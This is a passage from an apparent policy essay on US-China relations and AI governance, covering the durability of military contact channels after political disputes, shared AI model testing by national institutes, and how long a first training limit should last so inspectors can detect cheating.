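The channel also has to survive political quarrels. In August 2022 Beijing cancelled several military dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and in July 2024 Beijing suspended arms control talks over US weapons sales to Taiwan. Military contacts have since recovered, and officers met in Washington and Shanghai in November 2026. But the memorandum on preventing accidents that Beijing announced in September was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation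 of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). If Chinese and American engineers were still answering each other's alerts a week after new chip controls, that would be better evidence of a durable channel than friendly summits are. Sun makes the related point that frequent summits are valuable if they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents.

Shared tests would justify the next step if the Chinese and American institutes got nearly the same scores on the same models, including models that neither had seen before. It would matter even more if each government then held back a model from its own country that failed.

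The first limit on training should be mild enough that neither side would lose its position if the other cheated, and it should last longer than inspectors need to detect cheating. If they need six months to find a secret training run, three months without an alarm is almost no evidence that both sides complied. After a year, inspectors could check everything that happened in the first six months. If they found no violations, the governments would have some reason to accept a stricter limit.
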